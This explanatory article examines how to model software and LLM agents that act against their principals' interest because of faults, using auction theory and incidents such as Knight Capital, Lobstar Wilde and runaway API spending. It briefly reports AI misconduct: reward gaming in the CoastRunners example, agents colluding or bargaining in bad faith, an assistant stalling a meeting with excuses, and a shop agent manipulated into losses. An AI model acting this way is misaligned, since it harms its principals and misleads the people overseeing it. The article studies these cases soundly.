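# Buggy software agents: how to model agents that fail to act in their own interest

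## Why software agents are modelled as rational, and what a programming error changes

In a multi-agent system, several programs, usually with different owners, make choices that affect one another. Bidding programs compete for advertising space, trading programs quote prices to each other, and assistants built on large language models (LLMs) arrange meetings and purchases for their users. To predict how such a system will behave, researchers usually use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The standard prediction assumes that each program competently pursues its owner's interest. A program with a coding error, an outdated record or a wrong unit may not do so, which can make the prediction wrong for that program and for the programs that respond to it.

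### The basic terms

An *agent* is a program that chooses actions on someone's behalf in a setting where other agents also choose. One example is a program that bids for time on a shared computing cluster. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation that it acts for and that bears its gains and losses, such as the laboratory that needs the computing time. The *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal. If the laboratory values an hour of computing at 100 dollars and gets it for 60, its payoff is 40.

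A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. If everyone else drives on the right, the best response is to drive on the right. If u(a, b) is the payoff to an agent that takes action a while the others take actions b, then a* is a best response to b when u(a*, b) ≥ u(a, b) for every action a available to the agent. A *strategy* specifies an action for every situation the agent may face. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left.

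A *mechanism* is a set of rules designed so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome. For example, an auctioneer who wants an item to go to whoever values it most can raise the price until only one bidder is left. In *Computational-Mechanism Design*, Dash, Jennings and Parkes (2003) represent a mechanism as the strategies open to the agents and an outcome rule that turns their chosen strategies into a result, including payments.

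### The case for assuming rationality

The designer of a mechanism controls the rules but, as Dash and colleagues point out, usually cannot control the strategies, because the programs belong to parties with conflicting goals. The designer therefore has to assume something about how the programs will behave. Rationality is a convenient assumption because, given the payoffs, it often yields a prediction without anyone having to read the programs, which their owners are unlikely to share. Assuming incompetence does not yield such a prediction, since there are many ways to bid badly.

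A more substantive argument is that the rationality assumption fits software better than it fits people. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, accepts the usual complaint that game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of human beings, but thinks this view might suit software agents, which presumably have much better computational powers. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the aim of AI research as a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain the fit by noting that developers build AI agents to reach objectives with the actions and information available, which is how economists already describe decision-makers.

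Hadfield and Koh nonetheless resist the conclusion that economists can just relabel their existing models. Part of their evidence, now dated, is that the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic reasoning, and that many models barely beat guessing on profit-maximisation problems. Newer models do far better, at least in simple auctions. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had LLMs bid against each other in groups of three. Each bidder valued the item at between 0 and 49 dollars, and the rules made it optimal to bid that exact value. Four older models bid too low, by between 0.50 and 5.30 dollars on average, and some single bids missed by 10 to 20 dollars. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made no errors. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that GPT-5 mini bid almost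 exactly at equilibrium wherever bidders knew their own values and the experiment yielded usable bids.

Hadfield and Koh's other point, that an owner may be unsure what an agent is optimising even if it optimises well, has held up better. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for applying the economics of delegation to groups of AI agents. It lists a similar doubt among the objections to its position, which is that standard economic models assume agents maximise utility, and it is unclear why LLM-based agents would.

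Varian's argument has the same gap. Computing power helps an agent solve a problem, but a program that confuses dollars with dimes is solving the wrong problem, and more computing power doesn't correct that. Varian did observe that an agent needs to know a lot about its owner's preferences, such as the most the owner would pay. He was worried about privacy, but somebody can also enter any of these figures incorrectly.

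### Where a buggy agent fits

A *fault*, or bug, is a defect in code, configuration, data, memory or a trained model that can make an agent act wrongly. A *mistaken action* is an action that a fault produces and that leaves the principal worse off than an available alternative would. Computer scientists had a theory of faults long before they took an interest in incentives. *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2003) is still the most useful attempt to compare the two.

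In a peer-to-peer network the users' own computers, the nodes, relay the messages and do the work. Shneidman and Parkes imagine an auctioneer who asks three neighbouring nodes to pass on the announcement of a sale, expects many bids and receives three. Each neighbour wanted to win, so none had any reason to invite competitors. The traditional approach in distributed computing would count all three as faulty and try to ignore them. But one study of the file-sharing network Gnutella had found about 70% of nodes taking files without contributing, and a network cannot very well ignore 70% of itself. Shneidman and Parkes therefore distinguish four types of node:

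- *Obedient* nodes follow the prescribed protocol, even when it would be rational not to.
- *Faulty* nodes stop working, drop messages or, in what engineers call a Byzantine fault, do anything at all.
- *Rational* nodes maximise their expected payoff, given their beliefs about the network and the other nodes.
- *Irrational* nodes also strategise, but in a way that the designer's model leaves out. An antisocial node will accept a loss in order to hurt others; another node may lack the computing power to find its best strategy.

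The remedy depends on the type of node. In this scheme, incentives do not affect obedient or faulty nodes, because those nodes do not strategise. The designer uses redundancy and cryptographic signatures to protect against faults. Incentives do work on rational nodes, and the designer can sometimes make an irrational node rational by simplifying the mechanism.

A bidding agent might calculate in dimes but send its bids to an auction that works in dollars. Despite this defect, "faulty" describes it poorly, because its developers built it to strategise and it responds to incentives. If its principal's value rises from 100 dollars to 120, its bid rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If the auctioneer changes the rules, it works out a new strategy, but its bids are still wrong by a factor of ten. It is hardly rational either, since it loses its principal's money. "Irrational" comes closest, but the agent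 has neither an unusual preference nor a shortage of computing power, and simplifying the auction would not correct the unit.

Researchers have never agreed on these labels. In the same year, Dash and colleagues, again including Parkes, classed agents that are "irrational" because of a hardware or software failure as faulty, and put deliberately deviant agents in a separate adversarial class. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) uses "faulty agent" for deliberate behaviour. In one of its experiments, the term describes an assistant that stalls the scheduling of a meeting on purpose by replying promptly each time with a new excuse. By the definition above, that assistant has no fault because it is doing what its instructions require, so adding redundancy would address the wrong problem.

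LLM agents provide a purer example of wrong strategising than any unit error. In one condition, Zhu and colleagues reworded the auction rules to describe the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Under the ordinary wording, Claude Sonnet 5 bid its exact value. Under the new wording, it often correctly derived the equilibrium of a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids and each of n bidders should therefore offer only (n − 1)/n of its value, or two thirds with three bidders. Its average error rose from zero to 8.70 dollars, while the rewording did not affect GPT-5. Extra reasoning did not prevent the error, because Claude reasoned soundly from the wrong rules.

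### A bidder with a unit error

What a fault does to everyone else depends on the mechanism, and a two-bidder auction is enough to show it. In a *second-price* auction each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Varian gives a short proof that bidding one's true value is always optimal. A bidder with value v who bids b against a rival bid r has the expected payoff

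Prob(b > r) × (v − r).

The bid affects only the chance of winning, since the price is r whatever the bidder does. The bidder wants to be certain of winning if v is above r and certain of losing if v is below r, and a bid of v achieves both. Economists call such a strategy *dominant* because it is a best response to anything the other bidders might do.

Suppose the first agent's principal values the item at 100, the rival's principal values it at 150, and the seller has no use for it. Because of the unit error, the first agent bids 1,000.

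| | First agent bids 100 | First agent bids 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Rival | First agent |
| Price | 100 | 150 |
| Payoff to the first agent's principal | 0 | −50 |
| Payoff to the rival's principal | 50 | 0 |
| Payoff to the seller | 100 | 150 |
| Total value | 150 | 100 |

The faulty agent wins an item worth 100 to its principal and pays 150. The rival's principal, whose agent worked correctly, loses the surplus of 50 it would otherwise have had. The seller gains 50, and total value falls by 50 because the item goes to the party that values it less.

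Bidding 150 is still optimal for the rival, because it could win only by topping the faulty bid and paying 1,000 for something worth 150. The rival therefore does not need to model its opponent's bugs, although it has no defence against them either. Other losing bids are equally good for the rival. A bid of 999, for example, also earns it nothing, but raises the faulty agent's loss from 50 to 899. An antisocial bidder that knew about the bug could cause that loss at no cost to itself.

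In a *first-price* auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the same unit error costs the first agent's principal 900 instead of 50. More important for a modeller, the rival's best bid now depends on what it expects the first agent to bid, so it can change with the likelihood of a fault. If the first agent normally bids its full value of 100 and occasionally bids 1,000, the rival should ignore the possibility, because it loses in those cases whatever sensible bid it makes, and a bid just over 100 remains best in all the others. Errors that produce a bid below the rival's value of 150 can change its best bid. If the conversion runs the wrong way and the first agent bids 10 with probability p, a bid just over 100 earns the rival about 50 every time, while a bid just over 10 earns it about 140, but only when the error occurs. The low bid is better once p exceeds about 36% (140p > 50).

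When p is 40%, the rival therefore bids just over 10. In the 60% of auctions where the first agent works correctly, it bids 100 and wins an item that the rival's principal values at 150. Total value falls by 50 in these auctions, even though no agent has made a mistake. The loss comes from the rival's sensible response to the possibility of a fault.

An open ascending auction lies between these two cases. The natural strategy is to keep bidding while the price is below one's value, and this is a best response as long as the other bidders do the same. Dash and colleagues describe an exception, in which one bidder follows a "crazy" rule and will bid up to a million dollars once the price reaches a certain figure. The others do better to jump past that figure before the rule can trigger. Dash and colleagues use the example to distinguish equilibrium concepts by how much each agent must assume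 about the others. A dominant strategy requires no assumption about the others' rationality. The ascending auction requires common knowledge that everyone is rational, and the first-price auction also requires correct beliefs about the distribution of other bidders' values. A single buggy agent can do more to upset a prediction that depends more heavily on such assumptions.

First-price auctions are also harder to play. Shah and colleagues estimate from published experiments that human bidders miss the theoretical bid by 24.8% on average in first-price auctions and by 5.6% in comparable second-price ones. First-price auctions were also harder for the three larger LLMs they tested without extended reasoning. So bidders make larger errors in the format where they depend most on each other's competence.

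According to Hadfield and Koh, an AI agent's mistaken purchase harms its principal at given prices just as a human mistake would. Such mistakes leave prices undistorted if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent of one another and average to zero. The unit error fails the last condition because it always multiplies by ten. Independence is also doubtful where many principals run the same software.

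### Harm from competence and harm from incompetence

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three main failure modes that depend on the agents' goals: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where the agents ought to compete. It separates these from risks that arise from agents' "incompetencies or vulnerabilities" rather than from the competent pursuit of objectives. The broken bidder belongs in this second category, as do the agents in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) that notice a discrepancy but fail to act on it in their principal's interest.

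The distinction matters for forecasting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because those problems come from the agents' objectives. Faults do not reliably become more or less of a problem as agents improve. A better model may misread fewer auction rules, but it will still bid 1,000 if the software that submits its bids converts the currency wrongly.

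Some bad outcomes look like faults but come from agents that are working correctly. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they specified as requiring a move to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for the untrained versions, although each was following its own convention correctly. Competent agents can also cause harm that their principals didn't intend. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may bargain in bad faith or collude without their principals asking for it or even knowing. Someone who saw only that the second-price auction left the seller 50 richer and the stronger bidder with nothing could reasonably suspect a deal between the seller and the first agent.

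Anyone who models such a system therefore has to find out what kinds of fault its agents are prone to, and decide whether an unexpected action came from a fault or from a goal the modeller had not anticipated. The modeller then chooses a model of error that matches the fault: random slips in single decisions, a wrong rule that persists or that several agents share, or arbitrary behaviour by a few agents. The last steps are to estimate how often the mistakes happen and how much harm they do, and then to design rules and limits that still work when some agents are faulty.

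## Recorded failures and the kinds of fault behind them

### Knight Capital's order router

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American broker that then handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, traded more than 397 million shares while processing 212 small customer orders. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

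The agent was a router named SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed it a customer's order, the "parent", and it sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had bought or sold the whole amount. Its apparent interest was to trade the number of shares the customer had asked for and then stop. An old routine in the router, Power Peg, had once done this by keeping a running count of the shares already traded. The fault took nine years to build up:

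1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had formerly switched Power Peg on.
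4. In the last days of July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which went on sending child orders however many shares it had already traded.

Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Within 45 minutes, the router had turned the 212 orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per order. Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had never meant to buy. In another 74, it was "short" by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not have. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

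Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this, because an internal system sent them 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 that morning, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then watched a huge position build up in an account with a nominal limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC charged Knight with breaking the rule that requires brokers to have such controls. Finally, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which was a natural guess because the trouble had started on the day that code went live. This left the old code to respond to the flag on those servers too, and Knight sent out even more orders.

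In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. The SEC found that some other traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. As in the second-price auction with the unit error, others gained part of what the principal lost, and they did not need to know about the fault to do so.

Knight had suffered a smaller accident ten months earlier. One of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to generate live price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a review of the test data to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

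### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Lobstar Wilde was an LLM agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, its developer, Nik Pash (who writes as pashpashpash), describes giving it $50,000 in February 2026 and telling it to be itself and have fun. That instruction gives little guidance on what to do with money, so we have to infer the agent's interest from its habits. When people begged for money in its replies, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of a token that a stranger had created in its name, send the tokens to the beggar and post something aloof about it. The posts attracted attention, and each trade in the token paid a fee into the agent's wallet.

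On 22 February, a user asked the agent for 4 SOL (Solana cryptocurrency worth about $320) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of its token as usual, then sent the user all the tokens it had, more than 52 million.

The developer traces this to a tool call added to the agent's conversation record hours earlier. The tool's name exceeded the model provider's limit of 200 characters, and the provider rejected every request that contained the record, so the session could not continue. OpenClaw, the framework the agent ran on, tries to prevent memory loss when a conversation gets too long by prompting the agent to write anything important to disk and then summarising the older messages. But this safeguard responds to the conversation's length, and the conversation had crashed for a different reason. Summarising it by hand also failed, because that required a successful call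 to the model.

The developer therefore started a new session. The agent kept its personality, tools and notes, which were stored on disk, but lost everything it had learned only in conversation, including the fact that the token's creator had given it 5% of the total supply. At the developer's request, the agent read its old transcripts. It picked up its habit of giving tokens to beggars again, but did not learn what its wallet held. When the next beggar appeared, it bought the tokens first and checked its balance afterwards. The balance was accurate, but the agent treated all of it as the new purchase, as though the wallet had been empty before. It would have got the right number by checking the balance before and after the purchase and subtracting.

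The developer valued the tokens at roughly $450,000. *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User* (Le, 2026) gives a similar figure, while *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000 worth of all* (PANews, 2026) relays a much lower estimate from the crypto news site The Block. Le's figure and The Block's imply prices of about 0.84 and 0.48 cents per token, and the price was moving quickly. Nobody could have sold 52 million tokens at either price. CryptoRank, a crypto data site, reports that the market for the token held only about $300,000 of liquidity, so the recipient's own selling pushed the price down and raised only about $40,000. Le puts the proceeds at about $50,000. The proceeds are a better guide to what the principal lost than the paper value, although a patient seller might have got more.

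Even $40,000 may be too high an estimate of the loss. According to the developer, people mocked the agent, which led to trading that generated fees. He reports that the token's total market value passed its earlier level within an hour, and that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Sending $300 of tokens and keeping the rest would have been the obvious better choice at the time, but it would not have brought the publicity. It is therefore unclear whether the principal ended up worse off, so the case is more useful for studying the fault than for measuring losses.

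Accounts of the fault also differ. PANews reports speculation that the agent misunderstood a software interface, Le's headline attributes the fault to a decimal error, and according to CryptoRank, the agent itself blamed its inability to do arithmetic. The developer's explanation seems the most likely because it explains why the agent sent exactly its whole balance, which a misplaced decimal point would produce only by coincidence. But he is not neutral, since the attention benefited his project, and CryptoRank questioned whether the event was staged.

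### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

Knight and Lobstar Wilde each had a broken program. In a 2011 case, two programs did what their owners apparently intended and still produced an absurd result.

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Eisen watched the two new copies for more than a week and inferred both sellers' pricing rules from their prices. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

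Both rules have a plausible purpose. Eisen presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one from another seller to fill an order, so it charged enough to cover that cost and relied on its long record of good reviews to attract buyers. Against a competitor with a fixed price of $100, profnath's rule gives a reasonable price of $99.83, and bordeebook's gives an equally reasonable $127.06.

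Against each other, the rules feed back. If q is bordeebook's price at the start of a day, profnath moves to 0.9983q and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983q ≈ 1.268q.

Both prices therefore rise by about 27% a day and double roughly every three days. At that rate a book that starts at $100 reaches $23.7 million in 52 days. Eisen's general condition for this growth is that the product of the two factors exceeds 1. With profnath undercutting by 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook much above 0.17% would have caused the same spiral, only more slowly. If the sellers had undercut each other, the price would have fallen towards zero.

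Neither seller could have discovered this by testing its own program against fixed prices. An upper limit in either program could have prevented it, and Eisen noted that both programs lacked a sanity check on their prices.

Nobody reported a sale at these prices, so the sellers' loss was whatever business they missed while cheaper copies were available. If Eisen is right that bordeebook had no stock, it lost very little. Eisen and his colleagues soon considered how someone might exploit sellers whose prices an outsider could predict to five significant digits. A competitor who can see a pricing rule this clearly can plan around it, much as the antisocial bidder could when it raised the misbidding agent's loss.

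The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, in the usual ratio. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, 2011). Three days later, profnath was no longer competing, and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while a larger seller offered a better one for $197.67 (The Register, *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, 2011).

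### Language-model agents that overspend

LLM agents also lose money by making too many paid calls to a model. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case published in September 2026, drawing on a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial-services company had deployed an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its formatting tool failed on the record. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, at an average of about $3.30 each, and disrupted live business transactions. The company is anonymous, so this account is much less detailed than the SEC's, but it does explain what triggered the loop and how it ran.

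*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), published in June 2026, is a larger collection of similar failures. It catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which LLM agents overran their budgets. In each, the agent's apparent interest was to finish a user's task at a reasonable cost, and the person who ran the agent paid the bill. Most of the recorded losses are small. One user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that condenses long conversations. The largest loss, about $2,150 for a single user, dominates the catalogue's total.

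Khan looked on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, for agent-building software projects with at least 1,000 "stars" from users. Of these, Khan kept the 21 that offered some kind of cost limit or had a bug report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched their bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 entries that described a loss, a specific mechanism or an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers. These entries are the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

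Khan's breakdown of causes covers all 110 entries, including those in which nobody had reported an overrun:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats a failing step | 27 |
| The user or the software cannot see the true cost | 22 |
| Each call carries an ever longer conversation | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies | 13 |
| The framework has no budget limit | 12 |
| An agent hands work to several others, which overspend together | 11 |
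| The framework silently drops a setting meant for the model provider | 6 |
| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 |

These numbers are rough. When a second person assigned the entries to the same eight causes, the two raters agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They agreed far better, with a kappa of 0.84, on whether an entry was a bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment.

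The most relevant fault for a multi-agent model is one that lets several agents together overspend a shared budget. Suppose two agents share $10 and each wants to spend $6. If both check the balance before either records its spending, both checks pass and they spend $12. Programmers call this type of error a race condition. When Khan reproduced it, the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. With a lock that forced them to check and record one at a time, they stayed within the budget in every run.

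The catalogue cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times people ran these agents without trouble. The count of failures is also skewed, because Khan chose projects partly for having reported overruns and then searched them for more. The catalogue leaves out closed commercial products and reports in other languages. Yearly entries rise from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were building agents by then, and Khan does not read the increase as evidence that overruns became more likely.

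Khan also examined 20 of the most popular agent projects, without filtering for signs of overspending, to reduce the selection problem, and found relevant reports in 12 (60%). This suggests that overruns are not limited to a few badly written projects. But the 60% doesn't measure how often overruns happen, because a project with one overrun in a million runs counts the same as a project with one in ten.

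Maintainers often responded quickly, sometimes on the day of the report, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

### Where each fault enters

How a fault arose is a separate question from how it affects the agent's decisions. A technician's oversight left the wrong code on Knight's eighth server, but a modeller needs to know which part of the router's decision that code corrupted.

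A working agent has an objective u, which ranks outcomes as its principal would, and a belief ŝ about the true state of the world s. It chooses the action a that maximises u(a, ŝ), carries it out, and decides whether to continue. A fault can occur at any of these steps, or in how the rules of several agents combine. To locate a fault, one can go through the steps in order and find the first at which the agent does something a working agent with the same inputs would not.

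| Point of entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The agent pursues something its principal does not want | Someone enters $1,000 instead of $100 as the most the principal would pay |
| Perception or memory | The agent has a false belief about the world, the rules or its own holdings | Knight's router; Lobstar Wilde |
| Choice | The agent has the right goal and facts but picks a worse action | An LLM understands an auction's rules but bids too low |
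| Execution | The agent carries out a different action from the one it chose | A bidder calculates in dimes and submits the number as dollars |
| Stopping | The agent continues when it should finish or ask for help | The accounting agent |
| Interaction | Each rule works alone but the combination does not | The Amazon book prices; agents that overspend a shared budget |

Knight's router had the right objective and its next step followed from its record, but the record was wrong. Its failure to stop may look like a stopping fault, but a working router with no record of any completed trades would also have sent another order. Lobstar Wilde likewise made an ordinary gift based on a false belief about how much it had just bought. Knight's earlier loss from test data fits here too, as does Claude Sonnet 5's error in the reworded auction, where the model reasoned correctly about rules that did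 not apply. In all four cases, anyone who knows the agent's false belief can still predict its behaviour.

The accounting agent is different because, although its data contained an error, a sound agent given the same data would have stopped after a few attempts or called a human. Churchill calls the agent "under-specified" and argues that it did exactly what its builders had designed it to do. That fairly describes how the problem arose, but a missing limit on attempts is a defect in configuration, and so a fault in the sense used here.

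None of the recorded cases is a clear example of a faulty objective, but that doesn't mean such faults are rare. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may look to an outsider as if it has an unusual preference, in which case nobody records a fault.

Faults that enter at the same point can cause losses in different ways. Knight's router and Lobstar Wilde both acted on false beliefs about their own positions. Knight lost only about $115 per trade on average, but its router made 4 million bad trades. The accounting agent's loss also came from repetition. Lobstar Wilde's loss came from a single transfer that it could not reverse. An automatic halt after the first minute would have saved Knight most of its money but would not have helped Lobstar Wilde. A model therefore needs to represent both how likely a mistake is and how often an agent can repeat it before someone intervenes.

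Interaction faults are the hardest to fit into a model that treats error as a property of individual agents. A modeller can't assign a probability of fault to profnath's program alone, because whether it was faulty depends on whether bordeebook's markup was running against it. The modeller has to examine the rules together, using calculation if they are as simple as these two and simulation if they are more complex.

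Locating the fault also matters for repairing it. Knight's engineers removed the working code and left the faulty code in place. On Amazon, somebody corrected the book's price but not the rules that had produced it, and within days the price was climbing again.

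## Deciding whether surprising behaviour is a fault or a different goal

In most of the recorded cases, somebody who could inspect the program explained what had gone wrong, but a modeller often sees only the behaviour. If an agent sells an item for $50 when other sellers get $100 for it, the modeller has to decide whether the agent made a mistake or was pursuing something other than money. This matters for prediction because a seller with an unusual goal will probably keep selling at that price, while a seller with a bug will stop once somebody fixes the bug.

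### Three meanings of an agent's interest

An agent's "interest" can mean the objective in its code or instructions, the interest of its principal, or its *apparent interest*. The apparent interest is what an observer infers the agent is pursuing from its role, instructions or past behaviour.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares two definitions of an agent. In a standard computer science textbook, a rational agent chooses the action it expects to maximise its performance measure. In American law, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A program can meet the textbook definition and still serve its principal badly.

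*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted a program that would race, but they rewarded it for its score. The program found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course. A spectator who knew only that the game was a race would have concluded that the program was trying to win and driving badly, when it was actually pursuing the objective it had been given.

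A modeller needs the coded objective to predict what an agent will do, and the principal's interest to measure how much harm it does. The apparent interest is an estimate of both, so when they differ it must be wrong about at least one. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* uses the economists' term *agency loss* for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does, but a modeller cannot infer the cause of this gap from its size.

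### Rival explanations of a losing action

Desai and Riedl imagine a business whose software sells its product for half its value. Some losses are just bad luck, since an agent that takes a good bet and loses has made no mistake. If luck doesn't explain the sale, there are at least five other possibilities:

- *An unexpected goal.* The owner may want to clear old stock or do a customer a favour. Such goals are not rare: a sizeable minority of Gnutella users shared files without having to.
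- *A long-term plan.* A cheap first sale may bring the customer back or drive out a competitor.
- *Too little computation.* The agent may have stopped searching before it found a better buyer. This need not be a defect, because an owner may sensibly accept slightly worse deals in return for a cheaper model.
- *Manipulation by another agent.* The buyer may have talked the seller into it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related problem, the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has permission, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate.
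- *A fault.* The price list may be out of date, or the program may have a minus sign in the wrong place.

Several explanations can be true at once. Desai and Riedl cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop and people talked it into selling items at a loss. Manipulation could explain those sales, but Claude also turned down an offer at a 567% markup, which no manipulator would have wanted it to do. Poor judgement about prices would explain both.

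Armstrong and Mindermann propose defining manipulation using *regret*, the difference between what the best possible behaviour would achieve and what the actual behaviour achieves, measured by the victim's own goal. An agent overrides the victim's goal when it puts the victim in a situation where the victim's behaviour has high regret. They admit that this definition is broad, since it also covers merely failing to help someone act more rationally. It also requires knowing the victim's goal, which is what the modeller is trying to find out.

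### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that infer what humans want, but their argument applies equally to a person trying to work out what a program is for. It uses three objects. A *policy* π specifies what the agent does in every situation. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents the goal. A *planner* p is a decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and includes any errors the agent makes along the way. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

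p(R) = π.

The observer knows the agent's behaviour π and wants to recover its goal R and the procedure p that turns the goal into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. Every possible goal fits, because p could be a procedure that ignores R and always returns π.

Suppose that a seller can choose a high price, h, which brings in $100, or a low price, l, which brings in $50, and that it always chooses l. At least four pairs explain this:

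| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the lowest reward | R(h) = 100, R(l) = 50 | The seller is meant to make money but has a sign error |
| Choose the action with the highest reward | R(h) = −100, R(l) = −50 | The seller works correctly and its goal is to lose money |
| Choose the action with the highest reward | R(h) = 0, R(l) = 1 | The seller works correctly and values low prices for their own sake |
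| Always choose l | R(h) = R(l) = 0 | The seller has no goal and follows a fixed rule |

Watching the seller for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's whole policy from the start, including what it would do in situations that have never arisen, and the problem remains.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they show that this doesn't pick out the right pair:

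1. Applying p to R produces π, so any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the whole policy. No pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, it takes only a few more lines to write "always do this, with no goal" or "maximise a reward of 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". These empty explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes very little extra code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. A goal and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

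In the table, this double reversal turns the seller with a sign error into the seller that competently loses money, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which any chosen pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a human is more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify many biases in detail. This seems less likely for simple software. The shortest description of a broken seller's policy may well be "maximise revenue, but with a sign error". The true explanation would then be as simple as the empty ones, but the modeller still couldn't use simplicity to tell which is right.

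### What can decide

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these from observation alone. If we assume that firms prefer more money to less, we can rule out the possibility that a commercial seller wants to lose money. That assumption is safe for most shops but much less safe for people who share files.

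Evidence from inside the program can also help, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. If she wants money, she called because she trusted the odds. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she called because she took his confidence as a sign that he had the winning cards.

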